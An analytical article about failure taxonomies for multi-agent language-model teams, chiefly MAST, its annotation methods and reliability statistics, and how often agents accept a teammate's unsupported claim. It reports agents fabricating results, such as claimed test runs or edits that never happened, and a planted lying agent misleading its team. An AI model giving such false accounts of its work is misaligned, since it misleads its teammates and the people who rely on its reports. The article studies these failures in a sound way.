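# Why multi-agent language-model systems fail: what annotated traces show, and how often agents accept a teammate's unsupported claim

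## Agent teams, their traces and what counts as a failure

A multi-agent system is a team of language-model agents that work on one task by sending each other messages. These teams often fail, and some researchers read their logs, mark what went wrong and sort the faults into named types. The best-known list of these types is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has fourteen entries and which a group based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025.

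The same group released a software library that marks the faults automatically. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) use a three-message log in their tutorial for the library. Agent 1 writes that it needs the sum of 1 + 1. Agent 2 offers to help and says the answer is 3. Agent 1 thanks it and declares the task completed.

We can classify this failure by the kind of fault, by which agent made it, or by which agent let it pass. The fault was a wrong sum, a missing check, or both. Agent 2 made it, and Agent 1 let it pass by closing the task, even though it could see the 3 and could have added the numbers itself.

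This difference matters when someone tries to fix the team. Giving Agent 2 a calculator would prevent this error. Telling Agent 1 to check every answer would catch this error and many unrelated ones, but it would add extra work whenever Agent 2 is right. If Agent 1 has to redo every sum, there is little point in having Agent 2.

### Agents, frameworks and traces

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons, makes a plan, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and stores the result in memory. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues,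 2025), which introduced MAST, defines an agent more simply, as a prompt that sets its starting instructions, the conversation so far, and the ability to act on an environment. A multi-agent system is then a collection of such agents designed to interact.

Each agent in the team has its own instructions and its own context, which is the text the model can see when it writes its next message. Agent 1 therefore typically sees what Agent 2 sends but not how Agent 2 arrived at it. This separation is partly the reason for using a team. Qi and colleagues argue that as tasks grow, the skills they demand become hard to fit into one agent without conflicts in its prompt, context and objectives, and that splitting the work into roles reduces those conflicts. It is less clear whether the split improves results. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often perform only minimally better than a single agent,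 or than drawing several answers from one model and keeping the best.

A framework is the software that defines the agents' roles and which agents communicate with each other. Most of the systems in the MAST study follow one of a few arrangements. MetaGPT is an assembly line that imitates the standard procedures of a software company, with each role passing its product to the next. HyperAgent is a hierarchy in which a central planner directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. ChatDev is also a hierarchy, and takes a program through design, coding and quality control. AppWorld's agents form a star, with a supervisor at the center connected to agents that each handle one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. A star is similar to a hierarchy, since both put one agent in charge. Debate is another arrangement, common in the wider literature, in which several agents answer the same question,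 read each other's answers and revise their own before a vote or a judge decides the outcome.

Many teams also include a verifier, an agent instructed to check the others' work, for example by reviewing code or running tests. A verifier is usually a language model like its teammates, and the verdict it writes in the log is a claim that may be wrong. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) makes this point in its title and mechanically re-checks ten claims by agents that they had fixed something.

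A trace is the full log of one run: its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. The roughly 200 traces that Cemri and colleagues first analysed averaged over 15,000 lines each. The group has since released 1,642 traces as *MAD*, also known as MAST-Data. Each record lists the system, the model behind it and the task, includes the full trace, and marks each of the fourteen kinds of fault as present or absent.

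A trace is useful for questions about trust because it records an agent's action separately from the agent's report of it. If a tester writes that all tests passed, a reader can look for the test run in the trace, but the teammate who received the message often can't. *PCM: A Proof-Carrying Message Protocol for Verifiable Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) treats a tool result that comes from the agent's own process as an unverified claim, and proposes that a service outside the agent's control should record tool calls and sign the record.

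### A fault in the trace and a failed task

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system "does not achieve the intended task objectives". Failure in this sense concerns the outcome, while a fault is an event during the run, and either can occur without the other.

If an Agent 3 in the toy trace recomputed the sum and delivered 2, the team would achieve its objective, but an annotator would still have faults to mark because Agent 2 got the sum wrong and Agent 1 accepted it. The appendix to the MAST paper includes a real run like this, which reached the correct answer and was still marked for a fault. A team can also follow all of its instructions, check everything it can check, and fail because the problem was too hard for the model.

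The standard term for a named kind of fault, "failure mode", is a bit misleading. An annotator who marks one has found a fault, but that doesn't necessarily mean the run failed. The short description of a record in MAST-Data doesn't list the task's outcome among its contents. The distinction matters for any claim of the form "X% of failures come from Y", because a percentage of marked faults is not a percentage of failed runs.

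Counting successes takes much less work than reading traces, and it was enough to show that there was a problem. Cemri and colleagues studied seven open-source frameworks and reported failure rates for six of them, ranging from 41% to 86.7%.

| Framework | Arrangement | Benchmark | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | chosen by the developer | OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 41.0% |
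| MetaGPT | assembly line | ProgramDev (writing programs) | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One | star | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 62.0% |
| ChatDev | hierarchy | ProgramDev | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | hierarchy | SWE-Bench Lite (repairing existing software) | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | star | Test-C (tasks across several apps) | 86.7% |

The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, models from 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken, so the range shouldn't be taken as the failure rate of agent teams in late 2026. Cemri and colleagues also warn that the systems' rates are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, and only MetaGPT and ChatDev shared one. AppWorld's poor result may mean that a star topology is a bad way to organise agents, or that Test-C is hard, and we can't tell which from the chart.

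ChatDev's failure rate of 66.7% means that two runs in three went wrong, but it doesn't show developers what to change. The figure is dated, but the same limitation applies to newer models, as Cemri, Pan and Stoica argue in a later post about ITBench, a benchmark of tasks in running and securing computer systems. Traces from Gemini-3-Flash had 2.6 failure modes each on average, and traces from GPT-OSS-120B had 5.3. They describe Gemini-3-Flash as typically failing at a single bottleneck, while in GPT-OSS-120B one small mismatch sets off a cascade. The averages alone don't establish a cascade, since five unrelated faults would produce the same count. A developer would need the order of events in the trace to tell which had happened.

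Failures are harder to trace in teams than in single agents. Qi and colleagues describe how a local error, such as an invented fact or a misdirected message, can spread through successive rounds until the original cause is difficult to see. The agent that delivers the wrong final answer may have made no mistake other than accepting what another agent told it. Finding the agent and the step responsible is now a research problem of its own, called failure attribution.

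### Kinds of claim

"Believing what it was told" can describe different failures, because a teammate's message can be wrong in different ways. A team writing a program, for example, might have a coder, a tester, a manager, and a publisher that releases the result.

- An honest mistake is a false claim that rests on real work or real evidence. The tester runs the tests, all of them pass because the test file is out of date, and the tester reports that the program works.
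- An unsupported claim is one that nothing available to the speaking agent bears out, whether or not it is true. The coder writes that a library function accepts dates in any format, without having looked it up.
- A fabricated claim is an unsupported claim that presents an invented fact, result or action as real. The tester reports that forty tests passed, and the trace contains no test run.
- A faithful relay passes on someone else's claim accurately. The manager tells the publisher that, according to the tester, forty tests passed.
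- Acceptance is what a receiving agent does when it treats a teammate's claim as true and acts on it without checking. The publisher releases the program on the strength of the report.

Here, "honest" and "fabricated" describe how a claim relates to the evidence in the trace. Using these terms doesn't require a view on whether a language model can intend to deceive. Agents fabricate claims even in ordinary runs, where nobody has told them to lie. For example, the MAST paper's appendix describes an agent that claimed an edit that was never made.

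The categories in the list can be hard to tell apart. The 3 in the toy trace is an unsupported claim, because nothing Agent 2 had makes 1 + 1 equal 3. But the trace contains no working, so we can't tell whether the 3 was a mistake in arithmetic or made up.

A more serious problem is how to count claims that agents relay. Suppose a tester fabricates a report that forty tests passed, and the manager repeats it without adding "according to the tester". If a teammate's word counts as support, only the tester's claim is unsupported, however many agents repeat it. Otherwise, every agent that repeats the claim adds another unsupported claim. Two careful annotators could therefore report very different numbers for the same trace without either having misread it.

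Counting false claims misses unsupported claims that happen to be true. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) breaks 31,608 agent outputs on two sets of trivia-style questions into 85,022 separate claims and checks them against outside evidence. It classes 77,293 (about 91%) as supported, 5,540 (6.5%) as hallucinated, and 2,189 (2.6%) as unverifiable because outside evidence was lacking. A lucky guess can count as "supported" even if the agent had no basis for it, so this method can measure accuracy but not whether a teammate had good reason to rely on the claim.

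Mentioning a claim is also different from accepting it. An agent that writes "the tester reports forty passes, but I can't find the run" has mentioned the claim without accepting it. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When Truth Is Distributed*. They gave teams of five agents 120 stories in which an object moves from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had seen enough to determine where the object ended up. The agents exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. In one condition, all five were honest. In the other, an agent that had seen the last move gave false testimony about it. For each testimony, the experimenters counted the statements that referred to it and, separately, those that endorsed the location it pointed to.

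A majority of the four agents other than the potential liar reached the truth in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest and in 14.17% when one agent lied. The others adopted the false testimony more readily than its true counterpart. They also passed it on, and continued to do so after the experimenters had removed the liar from the discussion.

This is good evidence that a teammate can mislead current models (the teams ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with reasoning effort set low or off). It is weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary work, because the experimenters planted the lie. The agents also had no log to open or test to run, so they could only compare testimonies. That makes their acceptance more excusable than that of a publisher who could have looked at the test results.

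*PCM* gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order and makes a few factual claims to justify the refund. A digital signature on the message proves who sent it, but not that the claims are true. Once the receiving agent accepts a false claim, every agent downstream takes it as a premise.

Accepting a teammate's claim is not a fault in itself, though. Agents do it all the time in runs that succeed, and a team couldn't function otherwise. To blame a failure on it, a reader of the trace has to find the claim, establish that the speaker had no support for it, see that the receiver acted on it without checking, and have some reason to think that a check would have prevented the failure. MAST's yes-or-no marks don't record any of these steps separately. How many of the failures of agent teams come from one agent accepting another's unsupported claim?

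## How traces are turned into labels

Counting how often each kind of failure occurs requires labeled traces. To produce the labels in MAST-Data, experts first read traces and drew up a list of faults. Three annotators then tested whether they could apply the list in the same way, and a language model used it to label far more traces than people would have read.

### Drawing up the list

Cemri and colleagues started without a list of faults. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks, spending more than 20 hours each, and built the list from what they found. They used grounded theory, which sociologists developed in the 1960s as a disciplined way to get from interview notes to a theory without fixing the theory in advance. It suits agent logs fairly well because a checklist written beforehand covers only the faults its author thought of, and in 2025 there was little reason to trust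 anyone's guess about how agent teams fail.

The person reading a trace begins with open coding, which means attaching a short description in their own words wherever something seems wrong. In the software team from the previous section, a tester reports forty passing tests without having run any, and the reader might write "reports a test that didn't happen". In another trace, a reviewer approves a file without opening it, and the reader writes "approves unseen code".

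In constant comparison, annotators compare each new passage with earlier ones that have similar notes and decide whether they belong together. Both of these notes involve a missing check, so an annotator could merge them, or could keep them apart because the tester invented a result and the reviewer only skipped a step. Either choice is defensible, but merging them makes it impossible to tell from the labels how many testers invented results.

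Under theoretical sampling, the readers choose the next traces based on what their list of faults still leaves unclear. If every example of a missing check so far comes from a programming team, they might read some traces from a team doing mathematics. This is a good way to find new kinds of fault, but a poor way to estimate how common each kind is, because the traces are no longer a random sample.

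The readers stop at saturation, the point where further traces produce no new notes. Saturation applies only to the kind of traces they have read. Experts who reach it on five frameworks running models from 2024 can expect more such traces to add little, but their notes may not cover how a team of agents fails when it works for days on a newer model.

### Whether two people mark the same fault

A list like this is of little use if two people using it find different faults in the same trace. Three annotators therefore labelled the same five traces in each of three rounds. Between rounds, they resolved their disagreements and rewrote the definitions that had caused them. They continued until their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.88.

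The obvious measure would be the percentage of decisions on which two annotators agree. It works badly here because most faults are absent from most traces, so two annotators who mark very little will agree nearly all the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$ and subtracts $p_e$, the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck if each kept their own rate of saying yes but scattered the yeses at random. It then divides by the largest gain over luck that was possible:

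$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 15 traces, as many as the three MAST rounds put together. With fourteen yes-or-no decisions per trace, each makes 210 decisions. The numbers here are invented:

| | Ben says yes | Ben says no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says yes | 30 | 5 |
| Ana says no | 5 | 170 |

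The two raters agree on 200 of the 210 decisions, or 95.2%. Each says yes 35 times, or one time in six. By chance, they would both say yes in 1/36 of cases and both say no in 25/36, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 26/36, or about 0.722. Kappa is then (0.952 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or about 0.83.

If Ben were replaced by someone who never opened the traces and wrote "no" 210 times, that person would agree with Ana on 175 decisions, or 83%. The agreement expected by chance is also 83%, so the kappa would be 0, though 83% could look decent in a paper that reported only raw agreement.

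Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose breakdowns in software made of many small services, had two reviewers accept or reject 180 failure-mode labels. The reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the labels, but kappa was only 0.53. They accepted almost every label, and the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 94% agreement. The labels were probably good, since 95.6% were upheld in a senior author's final ruling, but the reviewers agreed only moderately on which few were bad.

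By this standard, 0.88 is a strong result, and it is much more informative than a raw percentage would have been. But there are reasons to discount it somewhat.

By the third round, the three annotators had spent two rounds arguing over traces and adjusting the definitions to fit them, so their kappa partly measures how well they could converge with practice. To address this, Cemri and colleagues ran a further round on two frameworks they hadn't used to build the list, and kappa was 0.79. That is still high, and it is a better guide to agreement on new traces. It doesn't show how well someone who had only the written definitions would do.

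The sample is also small, since five traces and fourteen modes give each pair of annotators only 70 decisions. If they say yes about as often as Ana and Ben, each extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.05, so two more disagreements per pair could explain the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.79.

The list of failure modes also changed between rounds. The human-labelled file released with MAST-Data covers four rounds, which used lists of 18, 17, 17 and 14 modes, and the codes do not match from one round to the next. If these are the three practice rounds followed by the round on unseen frameworks, as the order suggests, then the 0.88 was measured on a 17-mode draft, and the annotators used the final 14-mode list only once, with a result of 0.79.

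Finally, one kappa for the whole list can hide a mode on which the annotators agree no better than chance. Suppose that for one rare mode, Ana marks one trace out of 15 and Ben marks a different one. Their kappa on that mode is slightly below zero. These two disagreements are already among the ten in the table, so the overall kappa remains 0.83.

Other groups have found agreement harder to reach. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems, and a fourth decided the final labels after reading the traces and the others' labels. All three had matched the final label in 34.9% of cases, and none had in 18.7%. The fourth annotator also removed 16 labels of one category that all three had supported. This test was much stricter than MAST's, since a match required the same set of categories, the same main category and the same place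 in the run. MAST's labels record only whether a fault occurs somewhere in the trace, which is a good part of why its kappa is so high.

It's also unclear whether annotators should always settle their differences. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports hiring three experts to find the steps that caused failures, and argues that they "may reasonably disagree" because they start from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. Its benchmark keeps each expert's reasoning and combines their judgments into a ranking. In the toy trace from the previous section, one expert might blame the agent that added 1 and 1 to make 3, and another the agent that accepted the answer. If they discuss it until they agree, they will have a convention for such cases and their kappa will rise, but the label won't show that they disagreed.

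### The LLM annotator

Labelling everything by hand would have taken a long time. Who&When is a collection of 184 failed runs in which experts named the agent and the step to blame. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that this labelling took 84.3 person-hours, or about 27 minutes per trace. At that pace, one pass over the 1,642 traces of MAST-Data would take about 750 hours.

Cemri and colleagues used an LLM annotator, a language model that marks failure modes in place of a human. They prompted OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, with the trace, the definitions of the modes and some worked examples. According to *MAADBench*, this cost $1.80 per trace on average, and between $0.37 and $4.14 depending on the framework. At that average, annotating the whole dataset would cost about $3,000.

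Adding examples to the definitions raised o1's agreement with the human labels from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77. Presumably the definitions leave many borderline cases open, and the examples settle some of them for the model, much as the arguments between rounds did for the human annotators.

With examples, o1 had an accuracy of 94%, the share of all yes-or-no decisions on which it agreed with the humans. Its precision was 0.83, meaning that the humans had also marked 83% of the faults it marked. Its recall was 0.77, so it found 77% of the faults the humans had marked. These three figures imply that the humans said yes on about 15% of decisions, or roughly twice per trace. The 94% is less impressive than it sounds, because an annotator who always said no would have had an accuracy of about 85%.

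These error rates have little effect on the total count of faults. If a set of traces contained 1,000 faults, the model would find 770 of them and mark about 158 that aren't there, for a total of 928. That is only 7% too low, because the false alarms partly offset the misses. The labels on individual traces are less reliable, since 230 faults are missing and about one mark in six is wrong.

The averages are of little use for judging the labels of a rare failure mode. Suppose a fault is present in 2% of the 1,642 traces, or about 33. With average recall, o1 would find 25 of them. The published figures also imply that o1 raises a false alarm on about 3% of the decisions where the humans saw no fault. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 48 of the remaining 1,609 traces. The dataset would then show 73 cases of the fault, and nearly two-thirds of them would be wrong.

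This assumes that o1 raises false alarms at the same rate for the rare fault as for the others, and there is no particular reason to think so. It might instead mark ten traces as having this fault, all correctly. Both cases fit an overall precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.77, and there are too few human labels to decide between them. Cemri and colleagues count 21 traces as human-labelled, and a random sample of that size would contain no example of such a fault about two times in three.

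### What MAST-Data contains

The released dataset covers seven frameworks and eight benchmarks, with tasks in programming, mathematics, general knowledge and app use. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. The LLM annotator made all the marks, and a blank means no annotation is available. The marks are unevenly spread. Among the first ten records, all ChatDev runs on programming tasks, five have no mark on any of the first twelve modes and one has at least eight.

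The dataset also includes runs that succeeded. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, kept 1,048 of its traces after dropping those whose outcome they couldn't verify or whose run they couldn't reproduce. By their counts, 183 of the 1,048 reached the right result.

The human labels are in a separate file. The released file lists 19 traces, while Cemri and colleagues count 21. These traces come from the agreement rounds, during which the list of labels changed. About 1% of the material therefore has human labels, and only some of it uses the final list.

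There is still a good case for this method. The list was drawn from real traces, checked to see whether people could apply it, and tested on frameworks that hadn't been used to build it. The human labels were published along with the machine's, which makes the criticisms above possible. o1 agreed with the human labels at 0.77, about as closely as the humans agreed with each other on unfamiliar frameworks (0.79). Labeling all 1,642 traces by hand was impractical, and a dataset with known average errors is more useful than no dataset.

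The weakness in this defence is that a model's errors may be more consistent than a person's. Three tired annotators make mistakes in different places, but if o1 misapplies a definition, it can do so in the same way in every trace, and adding traces won't correct the error.

### Later tests of models as annotators

Several groups have re-examined the traces in MAST-Data or tested similar annotators, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no published study in which people re-label a sizeable part of the dataset with MAST's own failure modes.

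*MASIF* is the largest of these efforts. Huang, Narechania and Sinha had Gemini 3.1 Pro go step by step through the 1,048 traces, and 780 from other sources, looking for what they call implicit failures, local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. Because o1 was asked to mark something different, the new labels can't be used to confirm or refute the old ones. They do give some idea of how well a much newer model reads the same traces.

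Two people audited Gemini's labels on 45 traces, 35 of them from MAST-Data. Of the 73 labels that both reviewed, they agreed to keep 64 and did not agree to reject any. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, although only five of these were spotted by both. If all 21 are real, Gemini missed at least 22% of the errors in those traces, which is close to o1's miss rate on its own task. So newer models seem fairly reliable when they mark an error, but we should be more careful about what they leave unmarked.

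The missed and disputed cases mainly involved evidence from distant parts of the log, repeated signs of one underlying error, and unclear boundaries between an error and a step in breaking down the task. Distant evidence matters a good deal for claims between teammates. To establish that a tester invented the forty passing tests it reported, an annotator has to search the entire log before the report and find no test run.

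Three other models (GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) also labelled 90 of the traces. At least three of the four models agreed on 174 errors. Gemini had found 157 of these, but they made up only 69% of the errors it marked in those traces. At most one other model marked each of the remaining 70 or so. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how finely each model divides up an error. This is plausible, but it also means that the number of errors depends on which model does the labelling.

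Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than it looks. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for labelling traces, reports that two models labelling the same multi-agent traces agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. MAST's human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 on unseen frameworks. The models' higher agreement could mean that they are good at the task, or that they have learned from similar text and make the same mistakes.

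*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between human-model agreement and agreement between people. It reports a kappa between a human and a language model of 0.72 on failures taken from the literature and 0.81 on failures from GitHub. For a human comparison, a second annotator with 14 years of experience in computing labelled a sample that included 150 failures from GitHub, without seeing the earlier labels or the model's suggestions.

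*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, comes closest to a new test of MAST's own modes. A language model applied the fourteen modes to over 1,600 of the agents' failed runs. Because this model belonged to the same family as the advisor under study, a human checked 40 of the runs and chose the same main failure mode in 35 (87.5%). The human and the model agreed on all ten runs in two of the experimental conditions, eight of ten in a third and seven of ten in the fourth. With ten runs per condition, this spread may well be chance. If it isn't, the model labels some systems less reliably than others, and part of any difference between the systems' measured fault rates will come from labelling errors.

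Two smaller studies reused MAST-Data, and their results support only limited conclusions. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude re-annotated eight of the traces under another scheme, and one had a correct final answer and a purely procedural fault. Eight traces, most of them short, are not enough to estimate how often this happens. *ToMAS* (2026) started with traces that were machine-labeled as inter-agent misalignment, including 217 from MetaGPT, and produced 39 clean items for testing whether a model can keep track of what its partner knows. The low yield doesn't mean that the other labels were wrong, because a real misunderstanding between two agents can still make a poor test question.

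Checking o1's labels directly would not take very much work. One annotator working at the pace of Who&When's annotators could label 200 randomly chosen traces in about 92 hours, though logs of thousands of lines might well take longer. The six experts together spent more than 120 hours on the first 150 traces.

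## The fourteen failure modes of MAST

MAST sorts its fourteen failure modes into three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The table gives a short definition of each mode and its percentage in the October 2025 version of the paper by Cemri and colleagues. The percentages are shares of all the marks in the dataset, not of failed runs.

| Code | Failure mode | Meaning | Share of marks |
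|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System design issues | | 44.2% |
| 1.1 | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 | Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| 1.3 | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a step that is already complete | 15.7% |
| 1.4 | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and goes back to an earlier point | 2.8% |
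| 1.5 | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise that it is time to stop | 12.4% |
| 2 | Inter-agent misalignment | | 32.35% |
| 2.1 | Conversation reset | The conversation starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| 2.2 | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and doesn't ask about it | 6.8% |
| 2.3 | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the objective | 7.4% |
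| 2.4 | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share information that its teammates need | 0.85% |
| 2.5 | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what a teammate told it | 1.9% |
| 2.6 | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't match its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| 3 | Task verification | | 23.5% |
| 3.1 | Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is complete | 6.2% |
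| 3.2 | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or an agent checks only part of it | 8.2% |
| 3.3 | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result, but the check is wrong or inadequate | 9.1% |

Each category's figure is the sum of its modes, and rounding takes the total slightly above 100%.

Four modes (1.3, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.1) make up 53% of the marks. The five rarest make up about 9% in total, and they include some of the faults people probably expect from a team of agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent. Because these shares are so small, false positives from the LLM annotator could account for a good part of them.

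MAST has no failure mode for accepting a teammate's unsupported claim. If a publisher releases a program because a tester made up a report of forty passing tests, an annotator would probably mark the publisher's missing check as mode 3.2. A publisher who received no report and forgot to check would get the same mark.

### System design issues

The first category covers faults that Cemri and colleagues trace to how developers set up a system, including its prompts, roles and stopping rules.

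Their example is a program for Wordle, a game in which players guess a five-letter word that changes every day. The researchers asked ChatDev, the simulated software company, for a standard version, and it wrote one that used a small, fixed list of words. The request may have been too vague, so they tried again with one that ruled out a fixed list and asked for a random new word each day. ChatDev's new program still used a fixed list and had some new errors.

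This makes it hard to blame the user's wording. The fault could still lie with either ChatDev's workflow or the model inside it, because the model might also have written a fixed list on its own. Giving the same model the same request without a team would be a useful comparison. The second request is also harder than it looks, since a program without a word list needs another source of words.

An agent can break its role (1.2) and still do what the task requires. A tester that rewrites the code instead of testing it has left its role, even if the new code is exactly what the user wanted. This failure is rare in the data, at 1.5% of marks, perhaps because models are good at keeping to their roles or because annotators don't notice harmless lapses.

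Step repetition (1.3) is the most common mode. It covers only steps repeated "needlessly", because repeating a step is often right. A tester should rerun the tests after the coder changes the program, but rerunning them without a change would usually be a waste. An annotator therefore has to know what happened between the two runs to decide whether the second was a fault.

Failing to recognise when to stop (1.5) often looks like repeating a step (1.3). If two agents solve a problem and neither notices, they will probably go over the solution again, and an annotator could reasonably mark both modes. Together the two make up 28% of all marks, but we can't tell from the shares how often they describe the same part of a conversation.

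Mode 1.5 also covers both agents that the developer never told when to stop and agents that were told but carried on anyway. These problems need different repairs. MAST's name for the mode, "unaware of termination conditions", fits both, but *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), a study of agent teams that adapt their own structure, describes the first category as including "missing termination conditions", which fits only agents that were never told.

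Of the failure modes in the "system design" category, loss of conversation history (1.4) fits the name best. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the framework can keep only part of a conversation that grows too long. If it drops the message in which the user chose the programming language, the agent can't follow that choice, however capable it is.

### Inter-agent misalignment

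The second category covers breakdowns in coordination between agents. Cemri and colleagues illustrate it with an AppWorld run in which the supervisor tried to log in to a phone service through the agent responsible for it. The phone agent had access to the username format the service requires (a phone number, say, rather than an email address) but never told the supervisor, and the supervisor never asked. The supervisor kept using the wrong kind of username, and the task failed.

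The phone agent withheld information (2.4), and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification (2.2). Either agent could have saved the run by sending one more message. Neither had to make a false claim for the run to fail, so this breakdown between agents was not caused by one of them being too trusting.

"Withholding" also suggests intent, which the mode doesn't require. The phone agent was probably answering each request as it came, without working out what the supervisor would need to know next. Nothing in the case indicates that it held information back on purpose.

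In mode 2.5, the reverse of 2.4, one agent sends information and another disregards it. This is roughly the opposite of accepting an unsupported claim, since a coder that ignores a correct bug report has trusted its teammate too little. But the definition doesn't depend on whether the teammate was right, so a careless annotator could give the same mark to a coder that sensibly disregards a made-up bug report. Making agents more sceptical of each other might reduce acceptance of unsupported claims but increase this kind of failure.

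Task derailment (2.3) occurs when a team drifts away from its objective. For example, a team assigned to fix a login bug might notice untidy code nearby and spend the rest of the run tidying it. This mode overlaps with 1.1, because a team that has drifted will usually also break the specification. The Wordle program is a clear case of 1.1, since ChatDev built the right game but got a requirement wrong. If it had built a crossword instead, an annotator could reasonably have chosen either 1.1 or 2.3.

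The largest mode in this category, reasoning-action mismatch (2.6), can occur in an agent working alone. The agent might conclude that the bug is in one file and then edit another. It's still reasonable to file this mode under misalignment, because teammates often rely on what an agent says it will do. If a coder announces that it will fix the login page and then changes the payment page, the tester will test the wrong page.

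Mode 2.6 accounts for about 41% of the category's marks, though, and without it the category's share of all marks would fall from 32% to 19%. Conversation resets and derailment can also happen when a single agent talks to a user. Modes 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 are the most clearly about what one agent tells or asks another, and together they make up only 9.55% of all marks, so the category's 32% should not be read as the share of faults that arise between agents.

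### Task verification

The third category covers runs that end too early and results that nobody checks properly. In one case that Cemri and colleagues describe, a team produced a chess program that broke the rules of chess even though it compiled, meaning the computer could translate the code into a form it can run. Compiling catches real errors, but it doesn't test whether the program follows the rules of the game.

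This case could fall under 3.2 or 3.3. It is incomplete verification (3.2) if verifying means working through a list of checks, since the team did one and skipped the rest, and incorrect verification (3.3) if verifying means judging whether the program works, since the team judged wrongly. Cemri and colleagues' March 2025 version of the paper divides verification failures in two ways. Its main list separates "no or incomplete verification" from "incorrect verification", as the final list does, but its method diagram separates "weak verification" from "no or incorrect verification". Under the diagram's scheme, a reviewer who never opened the file would get the same label as one who opened it and misjudged it.

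The appendix to the October version gives a simpler example of 3.2, in which an agent works on a math problem about an aquarium and doesn't check its own work. The example involves no tester and no report from a teammate. Since 3.2 covers agents that fail to check themselves as well as agents that fail to check a teammate, the example is a good reason not to use the mode as a measure of how often agents accept a teammate's claims.

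Premature termination (3.1) is a slightly odd member of the verification category. A team that stops with half the program unwritten has failed to finish, but it has also failed to verify only if someone was supposed to confirm that the work was complete. MAST puts the opposite failure, in which the team doesn't know when to stop and goes on for too long (1.5), under system design, though a clearer stopping rule could well fix both.

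Verification faults are also hard to count because any team that delivers a wrong result has, in a sense, failed to verify it: a good enough check would have caught the error. If annotators counted every such case, nearly every failed run that produced an answer would be marked 3.2 or 3.3, and the category would be much larger than 23.5%. Annotators presumably mark a missing check only where they think it was reasonable to expect one. That is sensible, but it makes the category's size depend partly on their expectations. They expect a review when a team has a designated reviewer and notice if it's missing, but they might attribute the same wrong answer to something else when the team has no reviewer.

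### Where the modes run together

Cemri and colleagues point out that one symptom can have several causes. Missing information is the clearest example. Suppose HyperAgent's Planner doesn't know about a bug that its Navigator has found. If the Navigator never reported the bug, the mode is withholding (2.4). If the Navigator reported it and the Planner ignored the report, the mode is 2.5. If the framework cut the report from the Planner's context before the Planner could use it, the mode is loss of history (1.4), which belongs to a different category.

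The trace usually shows whether the Navigator sent a message. It is less likely to show what happened to the message afterwards, because it records everything the agents wrote but not what each agent could still see at a given moment. An annotator who finds the message in the trace may therefore mark the Planner for ignoring it when the Planner could no longer see it.

The paper's examples are not entirely consistent on this point either. Three example traces in its appendix involve a similar silence from HyperAgent's Navigator, but their labels differ. Details of each case may justify the difference, but the examples were meant to teach the modes to both readers and o1.

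The wording of the definitions also seems to leave many cases unsettled. According to the March version of Cemri and colleagues' paper, the annotators' kappa was only 0.24 in the first of three rounds, then rose to 0.92 and 0.84 in the next two. The reported 0.88 is the average of those last two rounds. New annotators who weren't part of the discussions between rounds may start out with agreement closer to the first round's than the third's.

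*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how outsiders fare with the list. It describes three failures of agent teams that had to estimate probabilities, and matches each to MAST:

- In one, criticism from peers led a team to drop a minority view that was correct. The paper puts this under inter-agent misalignment but doesn't choose a mode.
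- In another, the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without verifying that the evidence from earlier agents had any substance. The paper puts this under verification, again without choosing a mode.
- In the last, the agents moved towards the midpoint of their estimates. The paper says that this doesn't map cleanly to any mode and picks 2.4 as the closest.

The choice of 2.4 is puzzling because the paper describes that mode as agents interpreting the same target differently, while MAST defines it as withholding information. The pipeline case is close to a textbook case of agents accepting what a teammate gave them without checking, but the best-fitting MAST category also contains the aquarium sum.

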